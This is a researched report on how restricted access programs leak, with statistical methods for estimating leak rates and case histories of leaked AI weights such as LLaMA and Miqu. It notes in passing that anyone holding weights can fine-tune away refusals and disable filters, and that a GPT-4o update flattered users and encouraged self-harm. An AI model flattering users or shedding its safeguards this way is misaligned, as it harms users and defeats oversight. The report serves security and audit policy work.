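# How restricted access programs leak, and what that means for auditor access to model weights

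## What is a restricted access program, and why does the question arise for AI auditors?

A restricted access program gives a chosen group access to something withheld from everyone else. Film studios send unreleased films to award voters. Statistics offices show journalists new figures shortly before publication, governments clear some officials to read secret papers, and software companies tell a few partners about a security flaw before the fix is ready. The owner accepts some risk of a leak because it wants something the recipients cannot provide without access, such as a vote or a working defence. A leak occurs when someone the program did not approve gets the restricted thing, or the use of it, whether through a deliberate act, carelessness or a break-in.

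Developers of advanced AI models make the same bargain when they let in auditors, meaning people or organizations independent of the developer who test a model or check the developer's claims about it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for such auditing, which they define as outside verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their day.) They argue that the public cannot judge safety from what companies choose to publish, that some of the unpublished detail should stay confidential, and that companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. Companies already open their books and systems to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers, who are hired to attack a company's own networks. But an AI model's weights have few parallels in those fields,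 and they may be what a thorough auditor most wants to examine.

### What the weights are, and why holding them matters

Weights are the numbers that training produces. A language model turns text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies them by the weights and adds the results, and turns the output into a prediction of the next word. A large model has billions of weights or more, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable software and hardware.

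RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described the weights as an AI company's "crown jewels" because a thief who has them avoids most of the developer's spending. Developing a model takes data, research and enormous computing power. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the computing power to run the finished model and its architecture, the layout of the model before training. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at the time. Many employees have to know the architecture, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

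The size of the models reduces this risk a little. The files run to terabytes, which RAND believes makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so well-resourced groups pose most of the danger.

Someone who uses a model through a service sends a request to the developer's computers and gets an answer back. The developer can filter both, keep a log, ban the user or change the model at any time. The developer can do none of this once the weights are on someone else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person who holds the weights can switch off any filter outside the model, fine-tune the model (retrain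 it on chosen examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests, and use it without being monitored. That paper is about open-weight models, whose weights developers publish deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same dangers for stolen weights, and notes that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, are on average more capable.

No one can undo a public leak, either. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the weights, but it had no control over the copies people had already downloaded. Websites that host models can delete them, which deters casual users, according to the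 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person will find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. A developer that has been too cautious can still open its model later, as Tse and colleagues observe, but one that has released too much cannot reverse the decision.

Leaked weights may lose their value with time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a leak gives the world a model's capabilities some months early. That may be tolerable for a company's trade secrets, but if the model can help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, defenders could need those months to prepare.

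### Copy access and hosted access

A restricted access program can offer copy access or hosted access. Under copy access, the recipient holds the model's weights on their own equipment. Meta gave approved researchers this kind of access to its language model LLaMA in 2023, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Under hosted access, the recipient uses the model on equipment that the developer controls and never holds the weights.

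*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that a developer keeps some operational control over a model until it is downloaded, after which people can copy, alter, run or share it where the developer can't see. The paper analyzes public release, but the same applies when a single auditor has a copy. The developer then depends on the auditor's honesty and on the security of computers the developer does not run.

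Hosted access leaves fewer ways for things to go wrong, but some remain. A recipient can lend out a login, write down what they learn, or question the model in bulk and train an imitation on the answers, a technique called distillation. Know-how is especially hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, but the methods behind a model are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. An auditor who has learned why a model works so well could reveal it in casual conversation.

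### How deep the access goes

Access also varies in how much of the model's workings the recipient can see or change. AI researchers have adopted three grades that security testers have long used. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. White-box access lets the auditor see or change all of them, including the weights.

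*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these grades into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, intended to make the European Union's call for "appropriate" access concrete. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

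| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query it, including snapshots from training and versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; turn safety filters on and off | Topics in and left out of the training data, standing instructions to the model, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
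| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune it on the auditor's own data; see the probability it assigns to each output word; change how it picks words; see how the filters respond | Settings for tools and for running the model, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 (white-box) | See all activations (the intermediate numbers behind an answer) and gradients (how a change in each number would alter the result); fine-tune towards any goal; inspect the filters directly | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, rules on staff access | More than 20 working days |

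The AL3 row does not require the auditor to take the weights file away. Charnock and colleagues say that auditors can do white-box work on the developer's premises, or through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) borrow the same three labels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, but they include reading the weights themselves in AL3.

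*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. This arrangement allows gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms and fine-tuning. Of the capabilities the paper lists, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. How deeply an auditor can test a model is therefore a separate choice from who holds the weights, and the phrase "giving auditors the weights" confuses the two.

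The separation is incomplete. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities, such as the product of the weights and the activations that feed into them, would let a recipient reconstruct weights they were not meant to have. A small subset of the weights, by contrast, would probably reveal little. Charnock and colleagues note that even at the grey-box level, the probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. A rule that only forbids sharing weights would therefore miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, so someone has to check what information the interface reveals.

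### Four kinds of leak

In a deliberate release, a recipient knowingly publishes the material or hands it to someone outside the program. The motive may be money, principle or a desire to show off.

Information can leak through carelessness alone. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that a contractor for the AI company Anthropic left a folder open to anyone. The folder held guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. Nobody found evidence of malicious use, but the open folder would have allowed it.

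Misuse of credentials means that someone gets in with an approved recipient's login. A thief may have stolen it, the recipient may have lent it, or the developer may have forgotten to cancel it when the work ended. In August 2025 Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many firms had approved to connect to their customer records at the software company Salesforce, and had used them to extract large volumes of data. An intruder with such a login can use a hosted model even if the weights never leave the server.

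Covert theft is a leak to a party that keeps it secret, such as a foreign intelligence service or a competitor, and it may never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's statement two years earlier that at least one leading model had "irreversibly leaked", because RAND was referring to models that turned up in public. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, and the number of known leaks is a minimum for the true total.

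Real cases can fit more than one category. Stolen credentials can be the first step of a covert theft. Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, which is fair from Meta's side because Meta did not intend to publish the weights, but the person who uploaded them presumably did so on purpose. The categories are still useful because their remedies differ. A background check might screen out a person likely to publish secrets on purpose, but it will do little about a wrongly configured folder. A login that expires automatically prevents intruders from using a forgotten account, but it does not stop a recipient who already has a copy.

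### The dilemma for auditors

Deeper access makes audits better but also gives more people the chance to leak. An auditor who can only query a model (black-box access) may find a fault but can hardly show that there are none, because the possible queries are endless. Being able to inspect the model's internals and retrain it gives an auditor more ways to find hidden faults, but this access is also more useful to a thief. In workshops supported by Google, experts consulted by Hurel and colleagues rated the theft risk as high for access to a model's internals and medium for query access. These ratings are informed judgments, not measured frequencies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious about deeper access. It argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and avoids some of the risks of stronger forms, and that the case for going deeper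 depends on the context.

Charnock and colleagues think that auditors are unlikely to leak and that the risk can be managed with safeguards other industries already use. Casper and colleagues suggest that such safeguards could reduce the risk from auditors to about that posed by a developer's own employees. They add that employees may even be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to competitors, who try to hire them. But they doubt whether companies could enforce the rules on auditors as firmly as on employees without outside law to support them. Even an auditor as trustworthy as an employee would add to the leak risk that the developer's staff and suppliers already create, and the decision about access should depend on that added risk.

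Three features of a program could plausibly change that figure: breadth, vetting and technical controls. Breadth is how many people and organisations have access, and for how long. It tends to grow with depth, since more thorough tests take longer. Vetting covers the checks on recipients before and during their access. Technical controls limit or record what a recipient can do. For example, a server might block file exports. They don't include confidentiality agreements, which are promises about what a recipient will do.

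Past programs seldom allow a clean test of any of these, because few cases vary only one of them. An owner who badly fears a leak tends to admit fewer people, check them harder and lock down the equipment, all at once. The defences against model theft that Hurel and colleagues recommend also combine several measures, including sealed computing environments, logged sessions, personnel screening and contracts that require the destruction of data. If a small, well-vetted program with secured equipment goes ten years without a known leak, we cannot tell from that case alone which measure prevented leaks, or whether nobody wanted the material enough to try to get it.

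## How can a leak rate be estimated from a few known cases?

Ten years without a known leak would be weak evidence that a restricted access program was safe. A program with a 5% risk of a leak each year would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Calculations like this use the leak rate, which is the probability of a leak per recipient, or per program, in a year.

### From one recipient to many

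Suppose every recipient has the same probability, p, of leaking in a given year, and that one recipient's leak has no bearing on another's. Each recipient gets through the year without leaking with probability 1 − p. The probability that all N of them do so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the probability of at least one leak is whatever remains:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking in a year (p), the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten recipients and about 63% with a hundred. The risk with a hundred recipients is below 100% because several people would leak in some years and nobody would in others. When the risk is small, the number of recipients (N) times p is close enough.

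Time affects the risk in the same way as the number of recipients. Over T years, the exponent becomes N × T, the number of recipient-years. Ten recipients with access for ten years carry the same 63% risk as a hundred with access for one year. Twenty recipients with access for three months each add up to five recipient-years, for a risk of about 5%. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that RAND made cutting the number of people with access to sensitive systems a priority. If the formula holds, halving the length of their access would reduce the risk as much as halving their number.

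Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used this formula to estimate how often dangerous viruses escape from laboratories. US records for 2004 to 2010 contained four infections of laboratory workers that had gone undetected or unreported. An average of 292 registered labs operated over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 lab-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per lab per year. Klotz and Sylvester assumed that ten labs would work on modified bird flu for ten years, which gave an 18% chance of at least one escape. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 labs were doing such work as of 2017, which would raise the chance to 24%.

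Four infections are too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.5%, so the risk for ten labs over ten years could be as low as 5% or as high as 39%. Most of the leak records in later sections contain four cases or fewer.

### Two ways the formula fails

Some recipients are more likely to leak than others. Suppose that 90 out of 100 recipients are careful, with a 0.1% yearly risk each, and the other ten are careless, with a 9.1% risk each. The average is still 1%, and the chance of a leak somewhere in the group is 65%, close to what the formula gives. But the average doesn't show whom to admit. Removing the ten careless recipients cuts the group's risk to about 9%, while removing ten careful ones leaves it almost unchanged.

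Risk can also differ between programs, and then the average recipient's risk misstates a program's total risk as well. If each recipient has a 0.1% risk of leaking in half of all programs and a 1.9% risk in the other half, the average is again 1%. With a hundred recipients each, the safer programs have a 10% chance of a leak and the riskier ones 85%. A program picked at random therefore has a 47% chance, compared with the 63% calculated from the average risk.

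People who run a program often argue that theirs is one of the safe ones. *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, cites two very different estimates of the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per lab-year of starting a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same kind of data, adjusted for the special precautions in his own lab, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. Precautions surely lower the risk, but no record of accidents could confirm such a low figure. An auditor who promises exceptional security deserves some credit for it, but how much is a matter of judgment until there is a record to check.

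The formula also fails when recipients share a cause of failure. If everyone uses a model through the same server and someone configures that server wrongly, the material is exposed however many recipients there are. With c as the yearly probability of such a failure, the formula becomes

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^N

The table shows the effect of a 5% shared risk when each recipient's own risk is 0.1% a year.

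| Recipients | Chance of a leak, own risk only | Chance of a leak with the shared risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 14.0% |

Fixing the server would help far more here than cutting the list from ten people to one, which would barely help. Shared causes also distort counts of past cases. If thieves steal twenty recipients' logins through one supplier, an analyst who records twenty independent leaks instead of one failure will wrongly blame the recipients.

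Overlooking such connections can produce estimates that are far too low. The US Department of Homeland Security first estimated a more than 70% chance that a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas would let a virus escape during its 50-year life, then lowered the estimate to 0.11%. Klotz and Sylvester report that a National Research Council committee objected that the new calculation used optimistic rates of human error and mishandled the dependencies between failures.

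### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to measure p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light long ago. His model covers leaks by insiders, deliberate or accidental, and leaves out discovery by outsiders. He assumed that one leak is enough to expose the whole secret. If N people know it, the yearly rate of exposure is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the probability that the secret has come out after t years is

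L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

where e is the constant 2.718. For a few hundred people with a small p, this gives nearly the same answer as the simpler formula above.

To find p, Grimes took three scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each came out. For PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), that means a 50% chance over six years, or about 12% a year. Divided among 30,000 employees, that is roughly four in a million each a year.

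| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, he found that a secret shared by about 2,500 people would have a 5% chance of coming out within five years.

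The close match between PRISM and Tuskegee depends on very rough headcounts. Grimes used the NSA's entire staff for PRISM and the whole present-day officer corps of the US Public Health Service for Tuskegee. He knew these numbers were too high and chose them because they lower p. In the FBI case, changing the assumptions can produce estimates that differ by a factor of about 200. Grimes mentions that 28 analysts worked on the discredited hair comparisons. If only they had known, the rate would be about 0.4% a year, some 18 times his figure. If the secret had instead begun when the laboratory opened in 1932, which Grimes considers unrealistic, the rate would fall to 21 in a million.

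Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people could discover its secrets. He also objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which would make p too high. Grimes had conceded this was possible but thought his generous headcounts more than offset it. The two errors bias p in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

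Hagen also objects that a leak often exposes nothing. An AT&T technician alleged in 2006 that the phone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm before Snowden did, but little happened until Snowden produced proof. Grimes's six years is therefore the time to a convincing leak, and the first leak came earlier. Published model weights are different because running the file shows what it is.

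The estimate also depends on whom we count. Hagen reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy he exposed. Hagen finds this less damaging than Dentith does, because all three at least worked inside the institutions concerned. For an access program, N should therefore include everyone who can reach the material, such as a recipient's colleagues and IT staff, even if the owner approved only one person.

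The paper also contained a mathematical error. Three days after publication, a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that Grimes had used a changing number of people in an equation that holds only for a constant one. In his example of 5,000 conspirators who gradually die of old age, the probability of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the sum of φ over the whole period (formally, its integral). His conclusions about large hoaxes stood, because he had assumed a constant number of people for those. Access programs gain and lose recipients all the time, so estimating their probability of a leak requires the corrected equation.

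Another commenter complained that one of the three rates was more than 50 times the others, and that so few cases could not give a general value. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none. That justifies publishing the paper, but it doesn't make the numbers usable elsewhere. For a hundred recipients over ten years, the PRISM rate implies a 0.4% chance of a leak and the FBI rate about 22%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model to the pandemic, but it took its leak rate, p, from the earlier paper and converted it to a weekly rate, so it adds no new evidence on how often people leak.

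Little Atoms, an online magazine, questioned whether p stays constant over time, since some secrets matter less as they age. It could easily vary in an access program, since a film, for example, is worth most to a pirate before it opens. Motives also differ, because Grimes's whistleblowers were exposing wrongdoing, while a film critic or a model tester has less reason to leak out of conscience and perhaps more to gain from selling a copy. An estimate for an access program can use Grimes's method of counting people and years, but not his rates.

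### Programs with no known leak

Many programs have no known leak. Dividing zero leaks by the number of years gives a rate of zero, which is too optimistic. Doctors face the same problem when an operation has not yet gone wrong, and they have a shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) explains it. If the risk per operation is p, the chance of n operations without an accident is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For n above about 30, the answer is close to 3/n.

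Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%, depending on the series. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

For access programs, the unit can be one program running for one year. Six programs that each run for ten years without a leak make 60 program-years, so the upper bound on the leak rate is 3/60, or 5% a year. This bound is not a best guess. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 60 program-years would be less than one in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 program-years without a leak, and few kinds of program have a record that long.

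The rule also depends on somebody noticing the leaks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007), a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* (2022) illustrates this with burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% shows much less.

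If only a fraction d of leaks ever becomes known, the upper bound on the leak rate after n program-years with no known leak rises from 3/n to about 3/(n × d). For 60 such program-years, the bound would be about 25% a year if one leak in five became known. If only one in twenty did, it would be about 100% a year, which rules out almost nothing.

### What the public record leaves out

A leak rate can't be estimated from news reports alone, because programs that keep their secrets don't make the news. If a hundred programs each have a 1% yearly risk of leaking, about one will leak in a year, and a researcher who collects cases from newspapers will find that one and miss the other 99. Drug regulators have the same problem, because doctors and patients report side effects only when they suspect them. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review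 of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance warns against using these voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Famous leaks can show how leaks happen, but to estimate how often, a researcher has to choose a set of programs without regard to whether they leaked and then count the leaks among them.

Such counts are hard to make because owners seldom publish how many people had access, or for how long. Even biosafety researchers, who have official records, lack some of the numbers they need. The four infections behind Klotz and Sylvester's estimate occurred in labs at biosafety level 3, the second-highest, but the 292 labs in their denominator included other levels too, so their rate is probably too low. They asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the number of level 3 labs but did not get it. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues state in *Containing the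 accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) that there is no official worldwide count of level 3 labs.

The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. Merler and colleagues cite 11 laboratory-acquired infections reported to the CDC from 2004 to 2010, but Klotz and Sylvester counted only the four that had gone undetected or unreported. Using all 11 would nearly triple the rate. Counting leaks involves a similar choice about whether to include a folder that anyone could have opened but nobody is known to have opened.

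*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers share details of their defences against insiders mainly with regulators, in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit a public description. That is a good reason for confidentiality, but it may keep AI companies hard for outside researchers to study. Regulators might then be able to estimate leak rates that these researchers cannot.

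Covert theft is the most serious gap. Escaped viruses eventually make people ill, yet Merler and colleagues estimated a 5% to 15% chance that an escape would go entirely undetected. Stolen weights produce no such symptoms. The thefts that become public tend to be ones that someone could prove. *AI Security Priorities* describes one such case, in which a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

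Developers can't be sure of noticing a theft either. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* reports that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. In the adjusted rule of three, d may be close to zero for this kind of leak. If so, a clean public record sets no useful limit on the rate.

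### Combining a few cases with a prior guess

With so few cases, it makes sense to use whatever else is known about a program. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a prior, a range of beliefs about the rate before seeing the data, and updating it with each case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a convenient family of priors called beta distributions. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* leaks in *a* + *b* program-years. After *r* leaks in *n* further program-years, it becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*), whose mean is (*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

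Someone who knows little about a type of program might start with Beta(1, 9), which has an average of 10% a year and a likely range of 0.3% to 34%. If they then learn of two leaks in 40 program-years, their estimate becomes Beta(3, 47), with an average of 6% and a likely range of 1.3% to 14%. The range is much narrower, but its top is still about ten times its bottom. The table adds an optimist who starts with Beta(1, 99), and shows what each person would believe after 60 program-years without a leak.

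| Starting prior | Average estimate before any data | After 2 leaks in 40 program-years | After no leaks in 60 program-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 6% | 1.4% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

After the two leaks, these people's estimates differ threefold instead of tenfold. The choice of prior matters more where nothing has leaked. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials without an event, priors that statisticians regard as neutral can put the upper limit on the event's probability anywhere from near zero to 24%. They recommend choosing a prior that reflects real knowledge and reporting the full range of the result.

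They also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. Her estimated chance of having the disease was 1.8% using the rule of three for the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate, so the "cautious" figure made the danger look smaller. Similarly, overestimating how often a developer's own staff leak could make the added risk from auditors look trivial by comparison.

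A prior does not correct for biased data. If a researcher picked the 40 program-years because they contained two famous leaks, the update moves the estimate in the wrong direction and makes it look more certain than it should. There is hardly any data on covert theft to update on, so that estimate stays close to the prior.

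## How did model weights given to outsiders leak?

Since 2022, at least four AI models have leaked after their developers gave the weights to selected outsiders, and a fifth appeared online the day before its official release. Where the terms are public, recipients could copy the files freely, and only a licence prohibited sharing. Similar programs have had no known leaks, and a good explanation has to account for those programs too.

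### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each, on 24 February 2023. Researchers, government officials and members of civil society could request a copy through a Google Form, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that Meta decided case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a user called "llamanon" on the anonymous forum 4chan posted a torrent, a link that lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

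The most detailed account of how LLaMA spread comes from Shawn Presser, an AI researcher known online as shawwn, who helped distribute it. He began downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link, which Meta had apparently sent to the leaker and the leaker had included by accident. Using the link, Presser downloaded the model directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. He had it running within about half an hour and publicized the link. Meta disabled the link within two hours, but Presser put a full copy on another company's storage service within 90 minutes of starting work on a replacement. He assumes that thousands of people downloaded the model from there.

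Meta may have been able to identify the leaker from the stray link. Presser inferred that Meta generated a separate link for each approved person and could look up the one in the torrent, but Meta has not published a name. He also thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee. In a proposal for securing AI research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish mention speculation that the leak was intentional, as a way for Meta to avoid accountability, but they offer no evidence for it.

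Meta asked websites to take copies down. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that sharing models with researchers helps to evaluate them. The spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but Meta still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that the company would not give up its open research practices.

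US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal disagreed in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and said Meta should have known that the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, what technical safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model through an online interface or on Meta's own systems. The senators accepted that having the full model makes some research possible that closed systems do not readily allow.

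Their criticism of the vetting is plausible but hard to test, because we don't know who leaked the model or whether a stricter check would have stopped that person. Even a researcher with a long publication record could have uploaded the weights. Their question about safeguards is more revealing, because nothing in Meta's known arrangements prevented an approved researcher from copying the weights.

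Knowing how many researchers were approved would also help to estimate the leak rate. If 1,000 people had LLaMA for that first week, they had it for about 19 recipient-years in total, so one leak is a rate of roughly 5% per recipient per year. If only 100 people had it, the rate would be ten times as high. Either estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single leak.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* gives an example of how people who obeyed the rules were at a disadvantage. Stanford researchers had built a version of LLaMA called Alpaca and held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, even though anyone could by then download the original.

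### Mistral's early-access customers

Around 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test. It also reported that people guessed "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral is a French AI company, and quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on a smaller computer.

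Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the guess on 31 January 2024. In a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had made it for a few selected customers by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The main training finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B, so the customers had the weights for at most four months before the leak.

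Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer. He said the leaked copy was watermarked, but not whether the watermark had identified the leaker. He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. According to VentureBeat, he commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution". His account is the main evidence about the source, and a company has some reason to blame a customer rather than its own security, although admitting that a customer had leaked a model was also unflattering.

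This case resembles an auditor program more closely than LLaMA does, because Mistral chose a handful of organizations instead of inviting applications. Volkov and colleagues point out that the customers were business partners developing applications, not auditors, but treat the two kinds of access as similar because both involve sharing weights. Mistral's "few selected customers" could have meant dozens of people with access to the file. An auditing firm also has employees, most of whom its client may never meet.

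### Three leaks just before a planned release

Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion to researchers in August 2022. The public release followed on 22 August, according to Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that Hugging Face would host the weights for people with access and that a public release would come soon. It did not explain how the company would check applicants. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which relies on a single TechCrunch article, dates the incident to 17 August and reports that the model leaked on 4chan, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities. ActuIA also reported a leak before the public release. The 4chan users therefore had the model about five days before the public did. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak.

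A successor, SDXL 0.9, also leaked in the summer of 2023. Stability AI told researchers to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address and request the weights, and said that an open release would follow in mid-July. Recipients had to accept the *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement*, which covered only non-commercial research. Copies still reached torrent sites before the expected release on 18 July, as Civitai, a website for sharing image models, told its users. The leak came less than four weeks after the announcement.

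An academic address shows that an applicant belongs to a university, but it is weak evidence that they will keep the model private. The leaker may not have needed one, since Civitai mentioned that some testers and community creators also had the model early. Civitai had a copy too but refused to make it available to users until Stability AI agreed. It also warned that malicious files were circulating under SDXL's name, so people looking for the leak risked infecting their computers. Hugging Face acted against at least one leaked copy at Stability AI's request. In *Legal issue(s)*, the staff member multimodalart told the uploader that the page would become private, and the uploader deleted the files.

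The evidence for a leak of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model from Meta, is weaker. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* says the model was officially released on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that it had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* put the download at about 764 gigabytes and suggested that the owner of a Hugging Face page had failed to make it private in time. If so, the leak was due to carelessness, but it is unclear whether the owner was an outside partner or someone at Meta, so the leak may not have come from an access program.

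### Leaks without a recipient

Weights can leak even when the developer has given them to no one. In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems behind NovelAI, a service for generating stories and images, and its image model spread online. Anlatan, the company that runs NovelAI, asked GitHub to remove pages that linked to the leaked software, complaining that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and development code. No outsiders had been given the weights, so stricter vetting of recipients could not have prevented this leak.

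A developer can also withdraw a published model too late. Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and posted it elsewhere. Meta took less than two hours to close the LLaMA link that Presser had advertised, which was also too slow to prevent copying.

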